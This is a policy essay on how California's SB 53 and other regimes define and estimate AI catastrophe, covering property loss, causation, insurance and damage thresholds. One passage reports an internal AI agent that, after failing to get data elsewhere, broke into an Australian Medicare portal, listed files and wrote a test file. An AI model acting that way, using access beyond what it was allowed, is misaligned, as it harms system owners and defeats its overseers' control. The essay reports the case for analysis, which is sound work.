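Judges draw this line mainly because financial losses spread so far. A cut cable does little physical damage, but it can cost every business on the street money, along with their suppliers and customers. California's Supreme Court gave a similar reason in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses sued for lost income. The court held that they could not recover it for negligence, since the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The rule has exceptions,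 and people can often recover financial losses for fraud or breach of contract.

Many property insurance policies make a similar distinction by requiring "direct physical loss or damage". During Covid-19, many American businesses closed although their buildings were intact, and insurers refused to pay. In *Another Planet Entertainment v. Vigilant Insurance* (2024), California's Supreme Court held that the presence of the virus on a property generally did not meet this requirement.

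The distinction matters for AI because many of its harms can cost a great deal of money while leaving property intact. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Its examples include a false legal citation from a chatbot, a fake video of an executive used for fraud, and the failure of a model that many companies depend on.

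### Stolen money, stolen data and stopped services

SB 53's wording is broader than the insurers'. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the law covers loss of property as well as damage to it, and the property can be "tangible or intangible". The legislature also directed that the act be "liberally construed", which should encourage judges to read it broadly. But the law does not mention lost income, recovery costs or interrupted services.

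Stolen money almost certainly counts, so the money taken from the 10,000 firms probably would. California's Civil Code includes money in personal property, and SB 53 expressly covers theft and extortion, which are usually committed to get money. The July 2025 bill covered damage to "rights in money or property", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded, and legislators later removed the reference to money. A developer could cite that removal, but the argument is weak because the same revision added "loss of" property, which describes theft better than "damage" does.

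Erased data probably counts too. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a federal appeals court applying California law treated an internet domain name as property that a person could wrongfully take. If an AI agent destroyed a company's only copy of its designs, the company would have lost something it owned, even though computer files are intangible. The dispute would then be over what the designs were worth.

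Copied data is harder to classify because the owner still has it. Suppose an agent copies 12 million patient records from a hospital group, which then spends $100 per patient on warnings, credit monitoring and legal advice. The $1.2 billion total is the cost of responding to the theft, and the records are still on the hospital's computers. A trade secret would be different because much of its value depends on nobody else having it.

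Stopped services are the largest gap. Suppose an attack disables card payments for three days, shops lose $1.5 billion in sales, and $50 million of food spoils in warehouses that can't process orders. The spoiled food is clearly a loss of property, but the lost sales resemble the four batches that the steel factory never melted, so a court could leave them out. The counted loss would then be $50 million, far below the threshold.

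This also affects the imagined attack on power and water companies. Its $3 billion in losses would meet SB 53's financial threshold only if enough of that was damaged or lost property. If $2.5 billion was lost trade, the attack might not qualify, because its forty deaths are also too few.

The law expressly excludes losses in the value of equity, mainly shares. The California Legislature's committee analysis lists this among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The exclusion is sensible because a rumour can cut a large company's market value by billions in an afternoon. But it does not settle whether other financial losses count. A supporter of a broad reading could argue that legislators would not have needed the exclusion if only physical losses mattered. The reply is that a share is itself intangible property, so legislators needed the exclusion even if the law never covered lost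 income.

SB 53 is also inconsistent about when property loss counts. Developers have to report a theft of model weights only if it leads to injury or death, but the law's protections for employees who raise concerns also cover thefts that lead to property loss. If thieves used a stolen model to take $300 million from banks, the theft of the model would be a critical safety incident under the employee protections, but the bank losses would not make it one under the reporting duty.

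### Five events under four definitions

The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage did not involve AI, but it shows how the choice of harms can determine whether an event counts as a catastrophe. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. Parametrix, which insures against such outages, estimated the direct cost to the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. There is no established death toll. The computers were mostly undamaged, though technicians had to fix many of them by hand.

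The breach of an Australian Medicare portal did far less damage, but an AI agent clearly carried it out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, dates the breach to June 19, 2026. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or deleted anything.

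Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. It has not published a cost. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister ordered an urgent review to consider new laws and whether anyone had committed an offence.

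In the third case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. The fourth case involves sexualised images that users made with Grok.

The last and deadliest is the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission found that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Other counts are higher, such as the more than 170 deaths given in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

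The table assumes that each definition applied where the event happened. For the outage, it also assumes that an AI system wrote the faulty update.

| Event | Catastrophe under SB 53? | EU "serious incident"? | UK impact | OECD "AI disaster"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No: a mistake, not a listed act | Unclear: serious, but mostly reversible | High for essential services; 4 for a cost in the billions of pounds | Possibly, where hospitals could not cope |
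| Medicare portal, 2026 | No: no injuries or known large loss | Probably not | Minor, mainly security | No |
| Death of Adam Raine, 2025 | No: one death | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | 1 for deaths | No |
| Grok images | No: no known deaths or property loss | Probably, as a breach of rights | Depends on how many people it harmed | Probably not |
| Minab school, 2026 | No, despite 157 deaths | Yes in substance, if AI contributed, but military systems are exempt | 3 for deaths | Possibly, if AI contributed |

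None of the five would be a catastrophe under SB 53. This is reasonable for most of them, because the law is meant to cover extreme events and few people would put the Medicare breach in the same class as a pandemic. The agent's conduct does resemble the kind the law describes, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But it would not have been a critical safety incident either, because it injured nobody and apparently did not deceive OpenAI itself.

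The outage is more troubling. If an AI system had written the update that caused it, SB 53 would exclude billions of dollars in losses because an ordinary mistake is not on its list. The question of whether lost business counts as property would not arise. The EU's requirement that disruption be irreversible would give little weight to patients who needed a hospital in the days before engineers restored the systems.

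### When the answer depends on causation

The deaths in Minab were more than three times SB 53's threshold, so they exceeded it despite the uncertainty about the exact toll. AI's contribution to them is much less certain.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The compound containing the school had probably been on a target list compiled over decades, and the analysts had missed changes visible in satellite images. According to Just Security, a preliminary military inquiry similarly attributed the strike to outdated coding in a target database.

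Later reporting described a larger role for AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources in the military review said that Palantir's Maven system, which helps officers select targets, had recommended the site for attack on the first day. The records Maven used still labelled the school as a military facility, and some officers had trusted the system's recommendations too much.

These accounts are compatible. People could have left an error in the database, and Maven could have passed it on before anyone checked it. If officers would have attacked the compound that day without Maven, using the same records, the software made little difference, but if the speed of its recommendations led them to skip a check that would have found the school, it contributed to the deaths. The Pentagon's investigation might show which is true, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late October.

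The answer would probably not matter under SB 53, because a cruise missile with a conventional warhead is not one of the listed weapons and all the reporting describes people making the final decision. Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents, so lawyers would have to ask whether a frontier model had contributed materially or was only one component of a larger system.

The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Whether that exclusion would apply is in dispute, since UN-backed experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in its strikes on Iran (The New Indian Express, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026).

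The EU's test of causation is looser because it covers AI systems that lead to a death "directly or indirectly". This would make it easier to include Adam Raine's death. But there would still need to be evidence that the chatbot made a difference, and a transcript can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had written something else. Leung and colleagues describe the same difficulty in insurance, where AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool somebody used, the product that failed, or part of the background.

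### The case for counting only what outsiders can check

The best reason to limit the definition to deaths, serious injuries and property damage is that other people can verify them. A coroner can record a death and an accountant can value a burnt warehouse, but there is no equivalent record for damaged trust in elections. This matters when a law carries penalties, because it would be unfair to fine a company over public distress that two competent experts would score differently.

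Leung and colleagues list six criteria for an insurable risk. An insurer must be able to assess how likely a loss is and how severe it could be. Losses must happen by chance, be largely independent of one another, and have a limit. It must also be possible to cover them at an affordable price, and they must not result from the policyholder's intentional acts.

Loose categories can also make ordinary harm look catastrophic. Because British officials include mental health effects in casualty figures, an event that left 2,001 people mildly anxious would, on a literal reading, score 5 for casualties. Officials would presumably use judgement to avoid this, but a developer with a legal duty would need a written rule about how serious the effects must be.

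However, this argument supports counting whatever people can measure, which includes far more than physical damage. Perset and Aranda treat whether a harm is tangible and whether it is quantifiable as separate questions. A bank can state exactly how much thieves took from its customers, and a hospital can record how many hours its systems were down and how many operations it postponed. The destruction of a forest is tangible, but the value lost is very hard to quantify. A legislator who cares about verification should therefore not object to counting purely financial loss.

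Insurers already cover some losses caused by AI. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured companies against model drift, in which an AI model becomes less accurate as the world diverges from its training data. Leung and colleagues found other products advertised as covering false answers from chatbots or fraud with fake videos. This suggests that some insurers think they can price such losses. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers examined insurers' public statements, not their contracts or the claims they paid.

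### Harms that the narrow definition hides

The opposing argument is that counting only deaths and property damage leaves out the harms AI most often causes. Most of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues used to test their framework involved espionage, exposed data, humiliation, psychological harm or disinformation. Under SB 53, a campaign that drove thousands of people out of public life with fake sexual images would not count unless it also led to serious injuries or large property losses.

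A definition can also affect what companies look for. A developer that must publish its assessments of weapons and cyberattacks has a reason to hire people who can test for them. SB 53 gives it no such reason to find out whether an update harms vulnerable users' mental health, although a lawsuit or another law might. Regulators could come to believe that AI does little psychological harm because nobody has to measure it, much as counting only insured losses makes disasters in poor countries look small.

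A harm can be common without belonging in a definition of catastrophe. Colds are more common than Ebola, and a government would be right to plan for the two differently. The evidence that these harms are the most common is also weak, because the ten test cases are not a representative sample.

Databases built from news reports are not much better. The OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, classifies the Minab strike as a "clear case" of harm from an AI system. The monitor's summaries are AI-generated and do not represent the OECD's official views. The entry appeared about a month after Albergotti reported that people were to blame, so a count of such entries would combine cases where AI's contribution to the harm is disputed with cases where it is established.

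The evidence so far gives legislators a good case for adding purely financial loss to SB 53's threshold, while still excluding lost share value. They could count interrupted services separately, by people affected and hours lost, to avoid putting a price on missed surgery. Psychological harm and breaches of rights fit better in a duty to report, as in the EU's law, until assessors can agree on how serious they are.

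Harm to institutions is the hardest to include. Investigators can count the posts in an influence campaign, but it is very difficult to establish how many votes the posts changed or whether they made anyone trust the courts less.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A useful test would be to have several independent groups score the severity of harms in the same incident files, then compare their scores. If the groups agreed about psychological harm nearly as often as about financial loss, the objection that nobody can measure psychological harm would be much weaker. The early signs are not encouraging, because Gomez and colleagues had trouble scoring such harms.

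Insurance claims would help in deciding how to treat financial loss. If insurers use ordinary business records to settle claims for model drift and false answers without long disputes, a regulator could probably rely on the same records. Frequent lawsuits over the size of the loss would support a narrower definition.

To find out how much the narrow definition misses, regulators would need reports that do not depend on what journalists notice. For a year or two, they could ask developers to report every incident above a low bar, whatever the type of harm, and then apply both the narrow definition and a broad one to those reports. The narrow definition would look adequate if the incidents counted only by the broad one were mostly minor, but much worse if many people had lost their savings, jobs or health in them.

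Developers could produce better evidence on psychological harm, because they often release an update to some users before others. If they chose the first group at random, researchers could compare how often each group sought emergency mental health care, provided users consented and their records were protected. A clearly higher rate in the first group would be good evidence that the update had caused harm, even if nobody could identify which users it had hurt.

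## Whether the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can be stated

Even if regulators agreed on which harms count, they would still have to judge how likely an AI system is to cause them. An insurer needs a yearly probability to set a premium, and British officials need one to place a risk on their grid. The test in California's SB 53 is only whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", which a developer can answer without giving a number. Whether legislators could reasonably require a probability depends on how much anyone can learn from AI's short record, and on what could be used instead.

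### What four quiet years can prove

No publicly known event has met SB 53's definition of a catastrophe in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, and that one year's result does not affect the next. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of four years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)<sup>4</sup>, which equals 5% when p is about 53%. A statistician using the usual 95% standard would therefore reject any yearly chance above about 53%, but could not reject a lower one from this record alone.

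Four years without an AI catastrophe do not rule out a yearly chance of 53%, but they do not make 53% a sensible estimate, because they fit a chance of one in a million even better. The British register measures the likelihood of accidents over five years, and a yearly chance of 53% comes to about 98% over that period. The four years therefore leave every band of the British scale open, from under 0.2% to over 25%.

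| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly chance still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

To put the risk in the bottom British band on this evidence alone, officials would need about 7,500 quiet years.

Statisticians can get a single figure from a record like this, but the figure depends heavily on the method. A rule that goes back to Laplace adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a catastrophe and one without, and gives a chance of one in six for next year. A common alternative adds half a year of each and gives one in ten. With 300 real years, the choice of method would hardly matter.

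An analyst could also count conversations instead of years, which would give many billions of trials. But conversations with the same model are not independent, because a flaw in the model affects all of them. A billion harmless requests for recipes are also very weak evidence about what happens when somebody asks for help with a pathogen.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance is probably wrong as well. Trout and colleagues, who include staff of several insurers and AI developers, report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cybersecurity. No model had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts, by the latest count.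 The absence of an AI-run cyberattack in 2023 is little evidence about 2027, because the models of 2023 could not have carried out such an attack.

From public data for 2023 to 2025, Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year. On these figures, there were four times as many incidents after two years but about twenty times as much use, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. Meanwhile, the worst cases became more serious. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths. The incident data are noisy and combine very different failures, but even with perfect data, a falling rate of small failures would not show that large ones were becoming rarer.

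### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Insurers must decide whether to accept a risk even when past data are this sparse. The table shows how Leung and colleagues rated three AI risks against the six criteria for an insurable risk.

| Criterion | False answers from a chatbot | Employees' unapproved use of AI | Failure of a model that many companies share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Partly met | Met |
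| Insurers can assess likelihood and severity | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent | Met | Met | Not met |
| The largest loss has a limit | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| The price is affordable | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| No intentional act by the policyholder | Met | Not met | Met |

The failure of a shared AI model is uninsurable mainly because of accumulation risk. Thousands of policyholders could claim at once, and no affordable premium would cover the total. Better forecasts alone would not change this. Insurers have some evidence of how likely a failure is, because AI companies publish records of their outages.

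Since 2025, some insurers have been removing AI from their ordinary policies while others have begun to sell cover for it.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Armilla | Launches liability cover for AI errors; raises its limit to $25 million in January 2026 |
| July 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Launches liability cover for AI agents, up to $50 million |
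| Late 2025 | W. R. Berkley | Files an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes |
| December 2025 | Coalition | Announces cover for the cost of responding to deepfakes |
| January 2026 | Verisk | Its standard exclusions for generative AI take effect; US insurers that use its forms can adopt them |
| January 2026 | Testudo | Begins selling AI liability cover |
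| March 2026 | HSB, part of Munich Re | Launches AI liability cover for small businesses |

AIG, Great American and several other insurers have filed their own exclusions. Leung and colleagues examined 55 threats and found that Berkley's exclusion covers 39 of them. They count only three under Verisk's exclusion, but warn that a court could read Verisk's wording much more broadly.

The exclusions partly correct an earlier oversight. Insurers wrote most existing policies without AI in mind, so the policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. The industry calls this silent cover. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover in March 2026, and insurers had not charged for it. An insurer may add an exclusion because it has noticed this exposure, without having concluded that AI is especially dangerous.

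The new policies are also weak evidence that insurers can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The largest limit in the table is $50 million, a twentieth of SB 53's threshold for property damage. An insurer that can lose at most $50 million on a policy can tolerate a large error in its estimate of the probability. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers one model's failure across many policyholders, and no published claims record for any of the new AI products.

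Insurers also do not concentrate on the losses that happen most often. A companion study by Leung and colleagues compared the same threats with 3,054 reported incidents. Seven products cover model drift, although the study found no incidents of it, and only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent kind of recent incident. Drift may cause losses that journalists never hear about, but the number of companies that insure a harm does not show how common it is.

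### What a premium can reveal

Insurers sometimes quote a price for risks they have no record of, and the price is a clue to how likely they think a loss is. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws on conversations with insurers to estimate that they would charge the most advanced AI developers about 6–10% of the policy limit each year for catastrophe cover, for limits of up to a few hundred million dollars. Typical cyber insurance costs between 0.05% and 0.5%. Trout expects that insurers would refuse to sell cover much above $500 million. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

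Suppose an insurer charges 8% of the limit and expects to pay out half of its premiums in claims, which is about normal. Claims would match that expectation if there were a 4% chance each year of a loss that used up the whole limit. Over five years that comes to about 18%, which is in the second-highest likelihood band of Britain's risk register. But insurers also charge extra when they are unsure of the risk, so their real estimate could be much lower, and an outsider can't tell how much of the price is for uncertainty.

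Even so, insurers' cautious premiums can imply a more accurate probability than a detailed study gives. A 1975 report for the US government estimated that a nuclear reactor would suffer serious core damage about once in 20,000 years of operation, while a 1981 analysis found that insurers' premiums implied about once in 400 years. For a country with 100 reactors, that is the difference between one such accident every 200 years and one every four years. Trout cites a 1992 study of actual accidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate.

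This is good evidence that a rough estimate can be useful, but it applies less well to AI. The insurers may have been right because they charged for uncertainty, without understanding reactors any better than the government did. Core damage can also happen without hurting anyone, so engineers could check the estimates against accidents much smaller than a catastrophe.

Trout argues that insurance can also make companies more careful, especially about catastrophes that would harm outsiders. A developer that would go bankrupt long before it paid for all the damage has too little reason to prevent it. An insurer that would have to pay has a reason to inspect the developer, insist on precautions and charge more for dangerous practices. Insurers are unlikely to take on this role without a law. They usually enter a new market by selling small policies and learning from the claims. They can't learn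 about catastrophes this way, because the first claim could ruin them, so they tend to leave the market.

Trout would therefore require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. A developer could not meet this requirement with a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, but the developers could jointly own an insurer, which Trout prefers. With that much money at risk, the insurer would have to study how a disaster might happen instead of waiting for claims. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell safer developers from more dangerous ones, because insurers have struggled to make that distinction in cybersecurity. Trout concedes much of this, but replies that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage it from taking on too much risk. That is a reasonable argument for charging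 developers a premium, but it doesn't establish that the premium would be a good estimate of the danger. Companies such as AIUC could also profit from a requirement to buy insurance.

### What experts forecast

Asking experts is the easiest substitute for a record of past catastrophes, but their answers differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, exchanged arguments for months. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the institute's report, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 2%.

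If the danger stayed constant until 2100, those figures would come to about 0.8% and 0.14% over five years, and so fall in different British likelihood bands. Both are for an event that kills hundreds of millions of people. SB 53's threshold is far lower, so the chance of reaching it must be higher, but the forecasts do not show how much higher.

Estimates also vary with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% for one wording and 10% for another.

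Narrower forecasts are easier to use. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% a year if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over five years, these figures come to about 1.5% and 7%, which would move the risk from the middle British likelihood band to the one above.

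The typical expert did not expect a model to reach that level before 2030, but further testing indicated that one already had. This is a reason for caution about experts' forecasts of timing. Stating the condition is also useful because a reader who learns that it has been met can move from 0.3% to 1.5% without asking the experts again.

### A worked estimate of expected harm

Analysts can also build an estimate from smaller parts, some of which they can test. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then divide this total among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much AI would add to each.

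One kind is ransomware and similar attacks on large companies. The calculation has three steps:

1. Criminals make 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10%, or 5,000 attempts.
2. Of the added attempts, 60% succeed, because Mythos Preview completed 6 of its 10 attacks on the simulated network. That makes 3,000 successes.
3. Each success costs $4 million, so the added harm is $12 billion a year.

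The added harm across all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model, and $0.32 billion a year if the developer gives access only to customers it has vetted.

The calculation is clear enough for a critic to find its weak points. The 60% success rate comes from ten attempts on a test network, so the true rate could easily be much higher or lower. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the rate by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack, and got 8.4%. They kept the 60% figure in their totals and did not resolve the discrepancy.

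| Success rate | Basis | Added harm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4% | Multiplying the chances for each stage | $1.7 billion |
| 26% | Low end of the 95% interval for 6 successes in 10 | $5.2 billion |
| 60% | 6 successes in 10 | $12 billion |
| 88% | High end of the same interval | $17.6 billion |

The estimates for vetted access rest on even weaker inputs, which are assumptions about how many criminals would get through the checks. Anterola and colleagues have no measurements to support these assumptions. They also leave out the benefits of AI to defenders, which could be large against common crimes such as phishing. They describe the figures as illustrations of a method and warn against using them to decide whether to release a model.

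The example also doesn't match the law, because each successful attack in it costs $4 million, 1/250 of SB 53's threshold for a single incident. Three thousand such attacks cost $12 billion in total, which is also the expected loss from a 1% chance of one $1.2 trillion attack. Most people would call only the $1.2 trillion attack a catastrophe. An average can't distinguish the two cases, so insurers use exceedance probability.

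Only two of the ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion each time they succeed: attacks on critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and attacks that compromise systems across a whole country, at $10 billion. The inputs imply that AI adds about a 0.26% chance each year that an attack of one of these two kinds succeeds. Over two years, the period British officials use for deliberate attacks, that is about 0.5%, which falls in their second-lowest likelihood band.

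This number deserves very little trust, although it looks like the one that SB 53 avoids. In the same table, the baseline without any help from AI is six successful attacks on critical infrastructure a year, costing $3 billion each. That looks far too high, since NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017 and caused one of the costliest cyber disasters on record, led to about $3 billion in insured losses. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would come to $500 billion, which doesn't test whether the figures for the rarest kinds are realistic.

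They could not produce any figure for biological weapons. An attacker would have to complete several stages, from choosing an organism to releasing it. If each of six stages had a 50% chance of success, the attack would have a chance of about 1.6%. A model that made the planning stage certain to succeed would only double that, since the laboratory work would remain as hard. But nobody has observed enough attempts to know the real chance at any stage, and AI may also be making the laboratory work easier. Later data can prove an estimate for cybercrime wrong, but there is almost no data to check an estimate for biological attacks against.

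### Rough numbers and false precision

Supporters of rough numbers can point to the losses insurers suffered when they had none. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, in effect pricing the risk at zero. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. During Covid-19, life insurers, which had modelled pandemics for years, coped fairly well, while many insurers that covered business interruption had not considered a long lockdown and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers handle a danger much better once they have recognised it, even if their models are very uncertain.

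These cases are persuasive evidence that it helps to think through a danger in advance, but weaker evidence that it helps to put a number on it, because a written scenario with no percentage might have warned the insurers just as well. A number does help people see where they disagree, which a word such as "material" can hide.

Critics worry that a number will look more certain than it is. For example, the 2018 briefing paired a 3% yearly chance of an influenza pandemic with a far deadlier worst case, and a minister reading it would have had no reason to suspect the mismatch.

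The danger is greater when the person who calculates the number also benefits from a low one. Suppose a law imposed extra duties above $5 billion of expected harm a year. In the ransomware example, a developer could defend a figure of either $12 billion or $1.7 billion, depending on how it estimated the success rate, and would prefer the one below the threshold. The regulator would then be arguing about a technical assumption instead of asking whether the developer had taken precautions.

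Rough estimates of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe are more useful for comparing risks and finding weak assumptions than for triggering a legal duty. Legislators could keep "foreseeable and material" as the test and still require a developer to publish its estimate as a range, state the period it covers, and name the assumption that affects it most. Even a range as wide as 0.01% to 10% would be informative, because outsiders would know which assumption to investigate.

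### Data that would narrow the range

Near misses would help most in estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe, because they are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail on the same dangerous request, and that the first fails once in 10 such requests, the second once in 20 and the third once in 50. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together about once in 10,000 dangerous requests, and investigators can estimate this before any catastrophe happens. The estimate would be badly wrong if one weakness could disable all three safeguards, so investigators would also need to record how often the safeguards fail together.

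SB 53's incident reports will supply only part of this, since most of its reporting duties begin after someone is hurt. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool claims, incidents and near misses in one database. Insurers for American anaesthetists shared claims for a similar purpose, and doctors used the results to write safer procedures. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other improvements also contributed. AI insurers have a commercial reason to keep their data private, and those that use the new exclusions to avoid covering AI losses will receive fewer claims to learn from.

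Investigators also need to establish what an AI system did. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) proposes linking what the system had permission to do, what it did, and the loss that a policy covers. If a company keeps no record of an agent's permissions, an investigator may be unable to tell an AI failure from an employee's mistake. Even a large database of such cases would not be very informative.

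For cyberattacks, the most useful additions would be separate counts of each kind of attack, drawn from victim surveys and ransom payment records, and independent tests of developers' checks on customers. Auditors could try to open accounts under false identities and report how often they succeeded. The estimate for vetted access would then have a measurement in place of one of its weakest assumptions.

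Biological risk will remain harder to estimate, because nobody can ethically collect data on real attacks. Developers could run the same controlled trials, comparing how far people get with and without an AI model on harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. Experts from several fields could then estimate a range for the chance of success at each stage. Forecasters should also answer questions that events will settle within a year or two, such as when a model will pass a given test. Their scores would give officials a reason to trust some forecasters more than others, but would not prove that those forecasters were right about a catastrophe.

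## How large a loss must be

The likelihood of a catastrophe depends on how large a loss must be to count as one. An AI system is far more likely to help kill ten people next year than to help kill 10,000, so a legislature that asks developers about catastrophic risk has to set a threshold. California's SB 53 sets it at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

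### The thresholds side by side

The tables below compare those figures with thresholds from the other traditions and from the Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), for which US officials listed the events that could test the whole country's preparedness. The last column of each table gives the threshold divided by the population the definition covers, which for EM-DAT and Swiss Re's *sigma* is the whole world.

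| Definition | Smallest number that qualifies | Per million people |
|---|---|---|
| EU "serious incident" | 1 death | 0.002 |
| US national assessment, dam failures | 1 death | 0.003 |
| EM-DAT | 10 dead or missing | 0.001 |
| *sigma* | 20 dead or missing | 0.002 |
| China, top accident class | 30 deaths | 0.02 |
| SB 53 | 51 dead or seriously injured | 1.3 |
| UK register, "catastrophic" | 1,001 deaths | 15 |
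| UK Health Security Agency, "catastrophic" | 5,001 deaths | 75 |
| Netherlands, "catastrophic" | 10,001 deaths | 560 |

SB 53 falls in the middle of this list, though counting serious injuries as well as deaths makes its threshold easier to reach. Relative to population, the threshold is much lower than the British and Dutch ones. At the British ratio California's would be about 590 deaths, and at the Dutch ratio about 22,000. Dividing by California's population is debatable, though, because SB 53 does not require the victims to be Californians and people use the same models worldwide. Fifty-one victims are 0.15 per million Americans and 0.006 per million people worldwide. A ratio makes more sense for a government that wants to know how badly an event would hurt its own country than for a product sold in most countries.

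The next table covers financial losses, using exchange rates of $1.33 to the pound and $1.16 to the euro. The 2011 American figures are adjusted for inflation, but the Dutch figure, from 2009, is not.

| Definition | What it counts | Threshold | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism insurance, certification | Insured losses | $5 million | 2 cents |
| China, top accident class | Direct economic losses | $14 million | 1 cent |
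| PCS, United States | Insured losses | $25 million | 8 cents |
| *sigma* | Total economic losses | $136 million | 2 cents |
| US national assessment, floods and hurricanes | Direct economic losses | $140 million | 42 cents |
| SB 53 | Damage to, or loss of, property | $1 billion | $25 |
| US national assessment, cyberattacks on data | Economic losses | $1.4 billion | $4 |
| UK register, "catastrophic" | Economic cost | $13 billion | $200 |
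| Netherlands, "catastrophic" | Total losses | $58 billion | $3,200 |

These definitions count different things, so only the large differences between them mean much. One is that SB 53 sets a high threshold for money relative to its threshold for people. Dividing its $1 billion threshold by its threshold of 51 victims gives about $20 million per victim. The same calculation gives about $13 million per death for the British register, $7 million for *sigma*, $6 million for the Netherlands and under $500,000 for China. These ratios affect which disasters qualify, though nobody designed them as prices for a life. Under SB 53, a cyberattack that causes mostly financial losses has to be very large to qualify, while an accident that mostly injures people can be fairly small.

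### A threshold borrowed from a national risk assessment

The American assessment covered 23 kinds of event and did not use one threshold for all of them.

| Kind of event | Threshold in 2011 |
|---|---|
| Earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire | More than $100 million in direct economic losses |
| Cyberattack on data | $1 billion in economic losses |
| Cyberattack with physical effects | One death, or $100 million in economic losses |
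| Dam failure | One death |
| Accidental food contamination | 100 people in hospital and a response in several states |
| Armed assault or bombing | One death or injury |
| Nuclear attack, volcanic eruption, solar storm | None |

Officials at the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies chose these figures using expert judgement and the available data. They left some events without a threshold because an attack can frighten a whole country while killing few people. They also refused to put a dollar value on deaths. The assessment covers six kinds of harm, including psychological distress and displacement from homes, and officials reported each separately because they considered combining them infeasible.

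The thresholds determined which events were worth assessing. A dam failure that killed one person qualified, but nobody was calling it a catastrophe.

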